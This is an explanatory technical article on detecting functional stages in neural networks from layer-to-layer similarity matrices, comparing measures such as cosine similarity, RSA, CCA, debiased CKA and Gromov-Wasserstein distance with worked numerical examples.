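# Finding functional sub-components of a neural network from the similarity of its layers

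## Finding a network's parts without guessing what they compute

A neural network is a function built from simpler functions called layers. The first layer transforms the input, each later layer transforms the previous layer's result, and the last produces an output, such as a label for an image or a prediction of the next word. Training sets the numerical weights inside the layers. It does not require the network to divide its work in a way that people would recognise, but some networks do seem to work in stages, each carried out by a run of neighbouring layers. Locating those stages is one aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow.

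Researchers usually look for a stage by guessing that the network computes a particular intermediate quantity, then searching the layers for it. In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) take on a more modest task that needs no such guess. They try to detect how many distinct functions a trained network contains and which layers belong to each, without determining what the functions are. Their method compares the layers with one another and looks for groups of similar layers.

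### Layers, representations and the similarity matrix

To compare layers, a researcher feeds the network a fixed set of inputs and records the numbers each layer outputs, called its activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as the table of activations at one layer, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. Because each layer works on the output of earlier ones, the representation at layer 5 depends on layers 1 to 5 together and does not isolate what layer 5 does.

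In many modern networks a layer does not replace its input. It adds something to it, through what engineers call a residual connection. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, write such a layer as

f(h) = h + g(h)

where h is the vector of activations that enters the layer and g(h) is the update that the layer adds. If h₃ and h₅ are the activations after layers 3 and 5, it follows that

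h₅ − h₃ = g₄(h₃) + g₅(h₄)

so the whole difference between the two is the sum of the updates made in between. When those updates are small compared with h₃, or largely cancel, the two layers have similar representations almost by construction. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, makes two such additions in every layer. An attention module moves information between positions in the input (words, or patches of an image), and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

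Many papers use "block" for both this attention-plus-feed-forward unit and a group of such units. To avoid confusion, Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, call the single unit a "layer" and use "block" only for a run of consecutive layers grouped by some similarity criterion.

A similarity measure takes two representations of the same inputs and returns one number, often between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (equivalent). Applied to every pair of layers, it fills a square table, the similarity matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the similarity of layers i and j. Here is an invented matrix for a network of six layers:

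| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The diagonal is 1 because every layer is identical to itself. Layers 1 to 3 are all similar to one another, as are layers 4 to 6, but every similarity between the two groups is much lower. The layers therefore form two blocks, with a boundary between layers 3 and 4. Researchers usually plot the matrix as a heatmap, which shows the numbers as colours, so a block appears as a bright square on the diagonal. Gao and colleagues plot distances instead of similarities, so their blocks are dark squares.

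Blocks may not appear at all. Suppose similarity fell by the same factor with every step, say to 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between layers two apart, and 0.59 between layers 1 and 6. The ends of the network would differ a good deal, but there would be no more reason to draw a boundary at one point between them than at any other. *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (2026) contains heatmaps of a plain transformer that look much like this, with very similar neighbours and a smooth change through depth. Neighbouring layers can be similar throughout a network whether or not it has stages, which is a reason to compare all pairs of layers.

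### With a target function and without one

Gao and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the easier one, the researcher has a target function in mind, a specific quantity that some part of the network may compute. For example, if a network adds three numbers and the researcher suspects that it first adds two of them, the target is the sum of those two. At each layer, the researcher trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict the target from that layer's representation. A linear probe predicts the target as a weighted sum of the activations, and the remaining error is the layer's score. The layer with the smallest error is the best candidate for where the network computes the target.

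A linear probe can miss a layer that holds a function closely related to the target. Gao and colleagues give the example of a target sin(x) and a layer that holds sin²(x). No linear map links the two, and if x is spread evenly over a full period, their correlation is zero. The best linear prediction of sin(x) from sin²(x) is then 0 for every input, which is what a probe would predict without access to the layer. A more flexible probe does better, but it can recover only the size of sin(x) and not its sign, because x and −x give the same value of sin²(x). To find such a layer reliably, the researcher would have to search for functions of the target as well as the target itself, and there are infinitely many of those.

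In the harder case, which Gao and colleagues consider more realistic, nobody has a target for a probe to predict, so there is nothing to train the probe on. Using a later layer as the target for an earlier one doesn't solve this. The later representation is computed from the earlier one, so a sufficiently flexible probe could in principle always predict it, whether the change between the layers was large or small. A weaker probe's result would depend on which transformations the researcher allowed, and without a target there is no basis for choosing them.

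Gao and colleagues therefore compare the representations directly. They treat each layer as a function of the network's input and its representation as a list of that function's values. Two functions that give similar values on the same inputs count as similar, at least on those inputs. This comparison removes the need to name a target, but some of the difficulty with sin(x) can remain, depending on the similarity measure. A measure that detects only linear relations would also score sin(x) and its square as unrelated.

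The method depends on the inference that function changes where similarity between layers drops. Gao and colleagues write cautiously that less similar layers "may indicate boundaries of a sub-component", and they list as a limitation their assumption that the distances they measure correctly reflect functional similarity. Their use of "functional similarity" can mislead, because the survey by Klabunde and colleagues reserves that term for comparisons of whole networks' outputs and calls comparisons of inner activations representational. By the survey's definitions, the matrix measures only representational similarity, so the inference to function needs support.

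### Three claims about a block

A paper that reports a block may be claiming any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim about a group of layers is that their representations are similar. The similarity matrix is enough to establish this, but only for the chosen measure and inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should reflect. The inputs matter too, since a matrix computed on restaurant reviews doesn't show how similar the same layers would be on computer code.

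Calling the block a functional unit is a stronger claim, because it means that the block does a job of its own within the network. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) found blocks in a wide range of vision transformers, but they warn in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* that similar representations do not guarantee that a block is a functional unit. Layers may produce similar representations through entirely different computations, and a linear transformation or noise may make the representations of layers that do the same thing look different. Tomar and colleagues add that the block may not be a unit at all, because in a network with residual connections, a series of independent layers that each make a small update will also produce a square on the diagonal. They use the word "phase" only for an ideal stage of computation and treat the observed block as evidence of one.

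There is also some evidence that layers with similar representations do less work together. Kim and Lim measured how far one layer's update depends on what the layer just before it has written, which they take as a sign that the two compute something together. Across seven language models, pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to show less of this dependence. So a bright square in a similarity heatmap may mark layers that do comparatively little together, unlike what we would expect of a stage that builds up a result over several layers. The correlation is only a tendency and the two quantities are not interchangeable, but it is enough to rule out inferring joint computation from a heatmap alone. Showing that a block is a unit requires an intervention, such as replacing it with a simpler trained module (a surrogate) and checking whether the network still works.

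The strongest claim is that the block computes something a person can describe. Even a successful intervention does not establish this, because one can replace a part without knowing what it was for. Published papers differ widely in how readily they make this claim. *CAST* (2025) divides the layers of transformers into early feature extraction, middle compression and late specialisation, and presents clear transitions in the similarity matrix as confirmation that the three groups carry out fundamentally different operations. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026) reports a transition around the fourth and fifth layers of a transformer and suggests that later layers work on more abstract material, but calls this speculative because the study did not measure what information the representations contain. It describes the transition as a change in representational geometry. A similarity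 matrix can support that description, as well as the number and positions of the groups, but a name like "compression" requires other evidence.

### Where the method comes from

The heatmaps were first used to study image classifiers. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), and used it to compare every pair of layers within a network. In a network that they had made eight times deeper by repeating layers, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one, and simple classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. In a ResNet, an image network with residual connections, layers that worked at the same image resolution were more alike than layers that did not. The early squares therefore reflected surplus depth in the first network and the designers' own division of the layers in the second.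 Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, named the pattern "block structure". They found that a large square appeared as ResNets became wider or deeper, and also in smaller networks trained on less data. They traced it to a single dominant direction of variation in the activations, which the layers in the square passed along. In a blog post with the same title, Nguyen (2021) took the square as a sign that those layers might not be refining the representation efficiently, although a workshop version of the study, *Uncovering How Neural Network Representations Vary with Width and Depth*, notes that each of them still computes a nonlinear transformation of its input. Gao and colleagues proposed treating blocks as candidate sub-networks and the gaps between blocks as places where the function changes. To find them, they introduced a different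 measure, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which can compare layers of different widths.

### The procedure in order

Put together with the checks that later work has added, the search for sub-components runs as follows.

1. Choose a set of inputs and the points in the network at which to read activations, run the inputs through, and store one representation for each point.
2. Choose a similarity measure and compute it for every pair of representations to obtain the matrix.
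3. Place boundaries, by eye or with an algorithm, so that similarity is high within each block and low between blocks.
4. Rule out artefacts. A few inputs with extremely large activations can create a block, as can the architecture, so the same analysis should also be run on a comparison case that has no distinct stages.
5. Intervene on the blocks that remain, for instance by replacing, removing or exchanging layers, and measure what happens to the network's behaviour.
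6. Work out what each surviving block computes. Probes become useful again at this point, because the researcher now has a short run of layers to form a hypothesis about and a target to test.

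## Recording activations and measuring the similarity of layers

Researchers look for blocks along the diagonal of the layer similarity matrix. Their choice of where in the network to read activations, which inputs to use or how to score a pair of layers can create or remove a block.

### Where to read the activations

Recording at one site per layer, the layer's output, takes the least computation. Gao and colleagues did this for BERT, a 12-layer language model, because it was too large for them to compare every intermediate result. In a much smaller transformer, with three layers trained on arithmetic, they recorded 31 sites per layer, or 93 in all. Each layer had four attention heads, which are small attention units that run in parallel. The six sites in each head were its queries, keys and values (three linear projections of the layer's input), the scores computed from the queries and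 keys, the attention weights derived from those scores, and the head's output. The other seven sites in each layer were the layer's input, the attention module's output, the sum of those two, three points in the feed-forward network, and the layer's output.

Recording inside layers can show whether attention or the feed-forward network is responsible for a change. It also requires comparing sites of different widths. In this small transformer, the main vector had 128 numbers, each head worked with 32, and the feed-forward network had 512 neurons. A few of the sites are duplicates because one layer's output is the next layer's input, so each duplicate pair has a similarity of 1 whatever the network has learned. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 66 for 12 sites to 4,278 for 93.

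Internal sites also change the pattern in the matrix. In a network with residual connections, a site after an addition holds the running sum of all updates so far, while a site just before it holds one update alone. Suppose the running sum starts as h₁ = (1, 0, 0) and the next two layers add the updates u₂ = (0, 0.3, 0) and u₃ = (0, 0, 0.3). The later sums are then h₂ = (1, 0.3, 0) and h₃ = (1, 0.3, 0.3). These are the cosine similarities of the five vectors, in the order in which the network computes them:

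| | h₁ | u₂ | h₂ | u₃ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| u₂ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| h₂ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| u₃ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| h₃ | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The sums are nearly the same vector, while each update has little in common with anything else. Similarities therefore alternate between high and low along the rows for the sums, which looks like a checkerboard in a heatmap of a large network. Nguyen and colleagues saw this pattern in their ResNets and gave the same explanation. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) reports it for ResNet-50, where sites inside the residual units mostly resembled only themselves, and suggests that each unit makes a distinct modification to the running sum. But layers can make distinct modifications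 while doing the same kind of thing. In the example, the updates u₂ and u₃ have a similarity of zero, yet each layer adds 0.3 in a new direction.

An algorithm that looks for runs of similar neighbours will fail on a checkerboard similarity matrix, because every second site interrupts the run. Sorting the sites by type and building a separate matrix for each type avoids this problem. Kornblith and colleagues did this for a ResNet-62, plotting the sites after the additions separately from those inside the residual units.

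Papers also count layers differently. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) records activations before and after every batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch), every nonlinearity and every residual addition, so it can refer to layer 500 of a network whose official depth is 164. A boundary "at layer 300" in such a paper is at a recording site, and the reader has to work out which layer contains that site.

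### Inputs, tokens and scaling

The inputs have to vary in the property that the suspected stage processes. If every review in the set is positive, the matrix will not show that a layer separates positive from negative reviews.

Using more inputs makes the similarity estimates more accurate but takes longer to compute. Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs at random from about 3,600 for their arithmetic network, which cut the time for one Gromov-Wasserstein comparison from 2 minutes to 5 seconds. Comparing all 93 sites with one another would then take about six hours instead of about six days. A random subsample adds noise, so it is worth drawing a second one to check whether the blocks stay in the same place. Nguyen and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute, so they could go through the whole test set ten times in batches of 256 images.

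Transformers produce one vector for every token (a piece of text or a patch of an image), not one per input, so a researcher has to choose how to compare them. Jacobs and colleagues compare each token at one layer with the same token at another. A researcher could also average the tokens of each input, or keep only the class token, an extra token whose final vector many vision transformers use for classification. The choice can change where boundaries appear. In the vision transformers that Jacobs and colleagues studied, the class token changed direction sharply in the late layers while the patch tokens gradually moved towards a common direction, so a similarity matrix built from class tokens could contain a late boundary that is much weaker in one built from patch tokens. Treating every token as a separate row also makes the sample look larger than it is. For example, 25,600 rows could come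 from only a hundred reviews of 256 tokens each.

Centring means subtracting from each neuron its average over all inputs. It doesn't affect measures based on distances between inputs, because the average cancels, but it can change cosine similarity a great deal. Suppose the vectors at two layers share a constant offset of length 3, and the parts that vary with the input have length 1 and are unrelated. The cosine similarity is then 9/10, entirely because of the offset. A residual connection carries such an offset forward through the network, so an uncentred cosine matrix can have high values throughout even if the layers respond to the inputs quite differently.

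Multiplying all of a layer's activations by one number doesn't affect most similarity measures, but it does change the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Rescaling each neuron to the same variance is more drastic because it gives a neuron that barely responds as much weight as one that responds strongly. This changes which inputs count as close together. Kornblith and colleagues argue against ignoring scale in this way because the directions in which activations vary most are consistent across networks trained from different starting points and useful across tasks.

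### Five measures

Let X and Y be the representations at two sites. Each has n rows, one per input. X has p₁ columns and Y has p₂, one per neuron. The rows for input i are xᵢ and yᵢ.

The most direct measure is cosine similarity, averaged over inputs:

cos(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ · yᵢ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖)

The cosine similarity between two sites is 1 when every input's vector points in the same direction at both. The lengths of the vectors have no effect, but the two sites must have the same width, and neuron 5 at one must correspond to neuron 5 at the other. Separately trained networks lack this correspondence, because one may hold a rotated copy of the other's vectors. Within one network, residual connections largely maintain it, since each layer adds to the vector it received. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) argues on these grounds that residual connections remove the ambiguity about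 rotation, and supports this by comparing a simple network with and without them. The argument applies to the running sums that these additions produce, but not to keys, queries or feed-forward neurons, which have their own coordinates.

The other four measures avoid the problem, three of them by comparing relations between inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, begins with a table of distances at each site,

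D_X(i, k) = ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖

and the corresponding table D_Y. The score is the correlation between the two tables, taken over all pairs of inputs. Rotating or shifting a layer leaves every distance as it was, and multiplying a layer by a constant does not affect the correlation. The widths can differ, because both tables are n by n. RSA is really a family of methods, however. Many researchers replace the Euclidean distance with one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, and Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that rotations can then change the result. The reason is that the correlation subtracts each input's average over neurons, and a rotation alters that average.

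Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works with neurons. It finds the weighted sum of the neurons in X and the weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate most strongly across inputs, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are these correlations and p₁ is the smaller width, a common summary is

R²_CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_{p₁}²) / p₁

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same similarity after any invertible linear transformation of either layer, which is appealing because the next layer could undo such a transformation with its own weights. However, Kornblith and colleagues prove that no measure with this property can distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 500 inputs and layers of 768 neurons, weighted sums of the neurons can reproduce any pattern over the inputs, so all the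 correlations equal 1 and the whole network appears as one block. A variant called SVCCA drops the directions with little variance, and another, PWCCA, gives them less weight.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives more weight to directions with more variance. For centred X and Y it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. YᵀX is the table of products between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. The numerator also equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of (xᵢ · xₖ)(yᵢ · yₖ), which is large when pairs of inputs that are alike at one site are alike at the other. CKA therefore compares two tables of relations between inputs, as RSA does, but uses dot products in place of distances. Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling leave it unchanged, and stretching one direction more than another does not.

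The difference between CKA and CCA is clearest when two layers match only in part. Suppose each layer has two directions of variation, with variances 9 and 1, and the high-variance directions match exactly while the low-variance ones are unrelated. The mean squared canonical correlation is 1/2, since one of the two directions matches, but CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. A single high-variance direction can thus determine the CKA score, and that direction may come from a few inputs with very large activations, the dominant datapoints that Nguyen and colleagues identified.

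To choose between such measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different initial weights, then checked whether each layer's most similar layer in another network was its counterpart. Linear CKA picked the counterpart 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA and 10.6% for R²_CCA. This is good evidence against using CCA for image networks with wide layers. The evidence is much weaker for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well and R²_CCA did slightly better than most. The test also only concerns matching layers across networks, so a measure could pass it and still be poor at placing boundaries between sub-components within one network.

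Linear CKA can miss nonlinear relations between layers. When each layer has a single neuron, it equals the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations, so it misses the relation between a neuron that computes sin(x) and one that computes sin²(x). Kornblith and colleagues also define a version that replaces the dot product with an RBF kernel, a function that decreases with distance. With enough inputs, this version detects such a relation, although in most of their experiments it gave results similar to those of linear CKA.

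The Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance starts from the same distance tables as RSA, but it does not assume that input 1 at one site corresponds to input 1 at the other. It searches for the correspondence that makes the two tables agree best. A coupling π is an n by n table of non-negative numbers in which πᵢⱼ is the share of input i at the first site that is matched with input j at the second. With equally weighted inputs, every row and column of π must sum to 1/n. The GW distance, as Gao and colleagues write it, is

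GW(X, Y) = min over π of Σ (D_X(i, k) − D_Y(j, l))² πᵢⱼ πₖₗ

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. A value of 0 means that some matching of inputs preserves every distance. If a layer doubles all its activations, GW changes and CKA does not, because the formula subtracts raw distances. Gao and colleagues note that GW rises steadily as distances are scaled up, so that similar layers should still come out closer than dissimilar ones. That holds if all layers grow together. If only the late layers grow, they will look distant from the early ones for that reason alone, and dividing each distance table by its average prevents this.

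The table below compares the five measures. Costs are rates of growth for a single pair of sites.

| Measure | Changes to one layer that do not affect the score | Layers of different width | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Changing the length of any input's vector | No | n × p |
| RSA (Euclidean) | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | Yes | n² × (p₁ + p₂) |
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation, shift | Yes, with many more inputs than neurons | n × (p₁ + p₂)² |
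| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | Yes | The smaller of the two costs above |
| GW | Rotation, reflection, shift, any reordering of inputs | Yes | n³ for each step of the search, plus the distances |

For RSA and CKA, a researcher can compute each site's table once and reuse it for every pair, but GW needs a new search for each pair. Gao and colleagues use an approximate search, which can stop at a matching that is not the best one and so overestimate the distance.

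### CKA with few inputs

The usual way of computing CKA overstates similarity when there are few inputs relative to neurons, because its sum over pairs of inputs includes each input paired with itself. For unrelated inputs in a wide layer, the dot product of two different rows is close to zero compared with the dot product of a row with itself. Each layer's table of dot products therefore has large values down the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Any two such tables are similar, so CKA is high even if the layers compute different things.

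Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for the score of two matrices of independent random numbers. When both have p columns and n rows, it reduces to p / (p + n + 1). For a width of 768, which is that of BERT's smaller version, it gives:

| Number of inputs | Expected CKA of two unrelated random layers |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 |

The bias is smaller for real activations because it depends on a layer's effective number of dimensions, which is lower than its number of neurons when the neurons are correlated. Even so, a matrix computed on 100 inputs could have high values everywhere because of the bias alone. The bias can also produce a spurious block when the sites differ in width. With 100 inputs, the same approximation gives a similarity of 0.24 for two unrelated sites of width 32 and 0.84 for two of width 512, so the widest sites in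 a network would look similar to one another just because they are wide.

The correction removes the self-pairs. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the tables of dot products between inputs, and K₀ and L₀ the same tables with zeros on the diagonal. In place of the usual numerator, Nguyen and colleagues use an unbiased estimate from earlier statistical work:

HSIC₁(K, L) = [ tr(K₀L₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2(1ᵀK₀L₀1) / (n−2) ] / (n(n−3))

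Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and 1 is a column of n ones. HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, the quantity that CKA normalises. The second and third terms account for the centring. Debiased CKA is HSIC₁(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC₁(K, K) × HSIC₁(L, L). It requires at least four inputs and, unlike ordinary CKA, can be negative.

Because HSIC₁ is unbiased, Nguyen and colleagues can average it over small batches instead of holding a whole dataset's activations in memory. They average the numerator and the two parts of the denominator separately before dividing. Without the bias correction, batches of 256 images would be useless for wide layers. For two unrelated layers with 16,384 activations each (16 channels of 32 by 32 pixels), the random-matrix approximation gives a similarity of about 0.98.

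Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on random matrices and on brain recordings. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared the layers of two image networks with recordings from people who had looked at the same pictures, first in the correct order and then shuffled so that the recordings no longer matched the pictures. Shuffling hardly changed ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA fell to zero on the shuffled data and stayed slightly positive on correctly ordered brain scans, but it showed no similarity for the magnetic recordings.

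The shuffling test works equally well between two layers of one network and takes very little compute. Shuffling the rows of one layer's activations should bring the recomputed score to about zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) does this with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, and obtains a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054.

Leaving out neurons causes an error in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that CKA corrected only for the number of inputs underestimates similarity when the researcher records a sample of each layer's neurons. With Q neurons sampled from each of two layers, both with an effective dimension of γ, the estimate is about

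true CKA / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

For γ = 300 and Q = 200, two perfectly aligned layers would score about 0.40. Neuroscientists cannot avoid this problem because their electrodes reach only a fraction of the cells. In an artificial network, one can record every neuron, so the problem arises only if one drops some to save memory. Chun and colleagues provide an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling.

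Some bias remains even then, because CKA is a ratio and the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related distance that has one for its square:

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y)

Xiong and colleagues' bound on the error of CKD shrinks as inputs and neurons are added, at a rate that does not depend on how complicated the space of possible inputs is. The trade-off is that CKD is not normalised, so it depends on the scale of the activations, as GW does. They do not claim that CKD is better in general. For a heatmap of one network computed on thousands of inputs, the bias left in debiased CKA is too small to matter, as the shuffled score of 0.00054 suggests.

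### Should the matching of inputs be free?

Unlike the other measures, GW lets the matching of inputs vary, which Gao and colleagues consider an advantage. For example, suppose there are three inputs and each layer has one neuron. The inputs have activations 0, 1 and 3 in layer A and 1, 0 and 3 in layer B, so inputs 1 and 2 have swapped places.

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
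| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |

GW can match input 1 in layer A with input 2 in layer B, input 2 with input 1, and input 3 with itself. The distance between any two inputs in layer A then equals the distance between their matches in layer B, so the GW distance is 0, as it is for two identical layers.

Now match each input with itself. Two of the three distances differ by 1, and the formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3. The same objective comes to 4 × 1/9 = 4/9. RSA correlates (1, 3, 2) with (1, 2, 3) and gives 0.5. For CKA, subtracting the mean of 4/3 leaves (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3) and (−1/3, −4/3, 5/3). Their correlation is 33/42, or 0.79, and its square is about 0.62. CCA finds the same correlation of 0.79, since there is only one neuron on each side to weight. All of these measures register that something has changed. (Cosine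 similarity is no help here, because with a single neuron it reflects only the sign.)

When both layers belong to one network, the correct matching is known, because input 1 in layer A is the same review or image as input 1 in layer B. GW ignores this matching and computes its own. Shuffling the order of the inputs in one layer therefore has no effect on GW, although it should destroy any similarity and does bring debiased CKA to zero.

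GW can be 0 even when two stages of a network compute unrelated results. Suppose one stage takes two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 58, and computes a + b modulo 59, and the next stage computes a + 2b modulo 59. Each stage places its result on a circle of the same size, with 59 equally spaced points. Over all 59² inputs, every point on both circles receives exactly 59 inputs, so some matching preserves every distance and GW is 0. Linear CKA, which matches each input to itself, is also 0, but here that means the stages are unrelated. A method that looks for places where the function changes would need to find the boundary between these stages, and GW would merge them.

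Gao and colleagues chose GW mainly because it can compare layers that differ in width and in how their activations are distributed. RSA and CKA can do this too, without a free matching. Gao and colleagues also list formal advantages, including that GW satisfies the triangle inequality and doesn't require estimating high-dimensional distributions. Another argument they give for GW is that the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change the network's function. They describe the method as finding the best permutation of a representation's dimensions, but the coupling in their formula matches inputs with inputs and doesn't permute neurons. It doesn't need to, because the distance between two inputs is a sum over neurons, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. For the same reason, the order of neurons doesn't affect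 RSA with Euclidean distances. It doesn't affect CKA either.

The most direct argument for leaving the matching of inputs free is that it lets GW capture "much richer transformations across layers", because reordering the points in a layer doesn't change the distance. This is true in the sense that GW treats more pairs of layers as equivalent, but whether that is an advantage depends on the question. A layer that moves each input to the position another input had has changed how it represents every input, and the next layer will respond to each of them differently.

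They support the point with an experiment on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. For one batch of 16 reviews and five randomly chosen pairs of layers, they plotted the coupling that GW had found. Each coupling was a permutation that matched some reviews with others instead of with themselves. They conclude that Euclidean distance would probably have trouble here because it matches each input with itself, and that the Wasserstein distance probably would too because, although it searches for a matching, it compares activations at the two layers directly. But the permutations may not reveal anything about the layers. In a model trained to sort reviews into two classes, several reviews may sit at nearly the same distances from all the others. Exchanging two of them would then barely change the GW objective, and an approximate search could easily return such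 an exchange. The size of the gap between the objective at GW's coupling and at the true matching, which pairs each review with itself, would show whether the permutation had uncovered anything. The comparison also checks the search, because the true matching is one of the candidates, so a reported GW distance above its value means that the search has missed the minimum.

Gao and colleagues also report that reviews change neighbours between layers. They projected the representations to two dimensions and, for three reviews, compared the five nearest neighbours at the input with the five nearest at each layer. The average overlap, as a share of all the neighbours in either set, was about 0.26. Picking five of the other 15 reviews at random each time would give about 0.21, so either the neighbourhoods had changed almost completely or the projection of so few points was mostly noise. They say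 that GW can account for such changes, but it does not in the three-input example, where GW is 0 even though input 3's nearest neighbour is input 2 in layer A and input 1 in layer B.

A large GW distance is still evidence that two layers differ, because if even the best matching of inputs leaves the distances in disagreement, the true matching must too. The difference may come from a highly nonlinear operation, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but it may also come from a linear one, such as stretching the activations along one direction. A small GW distance is harder to interpret, which matters most for squares on the diagonal of a heatmap. The layers may represent each input similarly, or the cloud of inputs may have kept its shape while the inputs moved around within it. A dark square in a GW heatmap is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than a bright square in a debiased CKA heatmap.

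A simple way to keep GW's other features is to fix the coupling so that it matches each input with itself. The objective is then the average squared difference between the two distance tables. Gao and colleagues include essentially this measure among their baselines as RSM, and describe it as an approximation to GW with a fixed matching. Within one network, it would be more natural to call GW the approximation, since the fixed matching is the correct one.

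### Choosing a measure

For the outputs of layers in one residual network, centred cosine similarity measures only whether each input's vector still points the same way. It takes little compute and can detect a rotation, which matters if a later layer depends on particular directions. For sites of different widths, debiased linear CKA is the best default, and RSA with Euclidean distances is a reasonable second choice. CCA is suitable for testing whether two layers contain the same linearly available information, regardless of its strength, provided there are many more inputs than neurons. The fixed-matching version of the GW objective is useful when the size of a change matters as well as its pattern.

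GW is suited to cases where no true matching exists. For example, one might compare how a network arranges a set of English sentences with how it arranges an unrelated set of French ones, or ask only whether the overall shape of the cloud of inputs has changed from one layer to the next. Gao and colleagues report that GW's heatmaps look clearer than the alternatives for BERT and a small ResNet, but GW leaves out some differences between layers, so clearer heatmaps are not evidence of accuracy.

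Using two measures on the same activations can also help explain a boundary. If cosine similarity drops between two layers but CKA does not, the layers differ by something close to a rotation. High CKA with low CCA suggests a change in the directions with little variance. If CKA drops but GW, computed on rescaled distances, stays near zero, the inputs have swapped positions within a point cloud of the same shape, which is an important change to detect when searching for a new function.

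## Placing boundaries in the similarity matrix

Researchers often place boundaries by eye, but two people can place them differently on the same heatmap. An algorithm makes the decision repeatable, although it also makes it easy to report boundaries that aren't there. Two invented matrices for six-layer networks, both with 1 on the diagonal, show how this happens.

In the stepped matrix, layers 1 to 3 have a similarity of 0.9 with one another, as do layers 4 to 6, and every similarity between the two groups is 0.5. This network has two blocks, with a boundary after layer 3. In the drifting matrix, the similarity of layers i and j is

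S(i, j) = 1 − 0.1 |i − j|

so layer 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with layer 2, 0.8 with layer 3, and so on down to 0.5 with layer 6. This network drifts steadily and has no boundary to find.

### Drops between adjacent layers

The simplest procedure uses only the entries next to the diagonal. The researcher lists the similarity of layers 1 and 2, of layers 2 and 3, and so on, and places a boundary wherever the value is much lower than the rest. For the stepped matrix the list is 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, so the procedure correctly places one boundary, after layer 3. For the drifting matrix all five values are 0.9, so it correctly places none.

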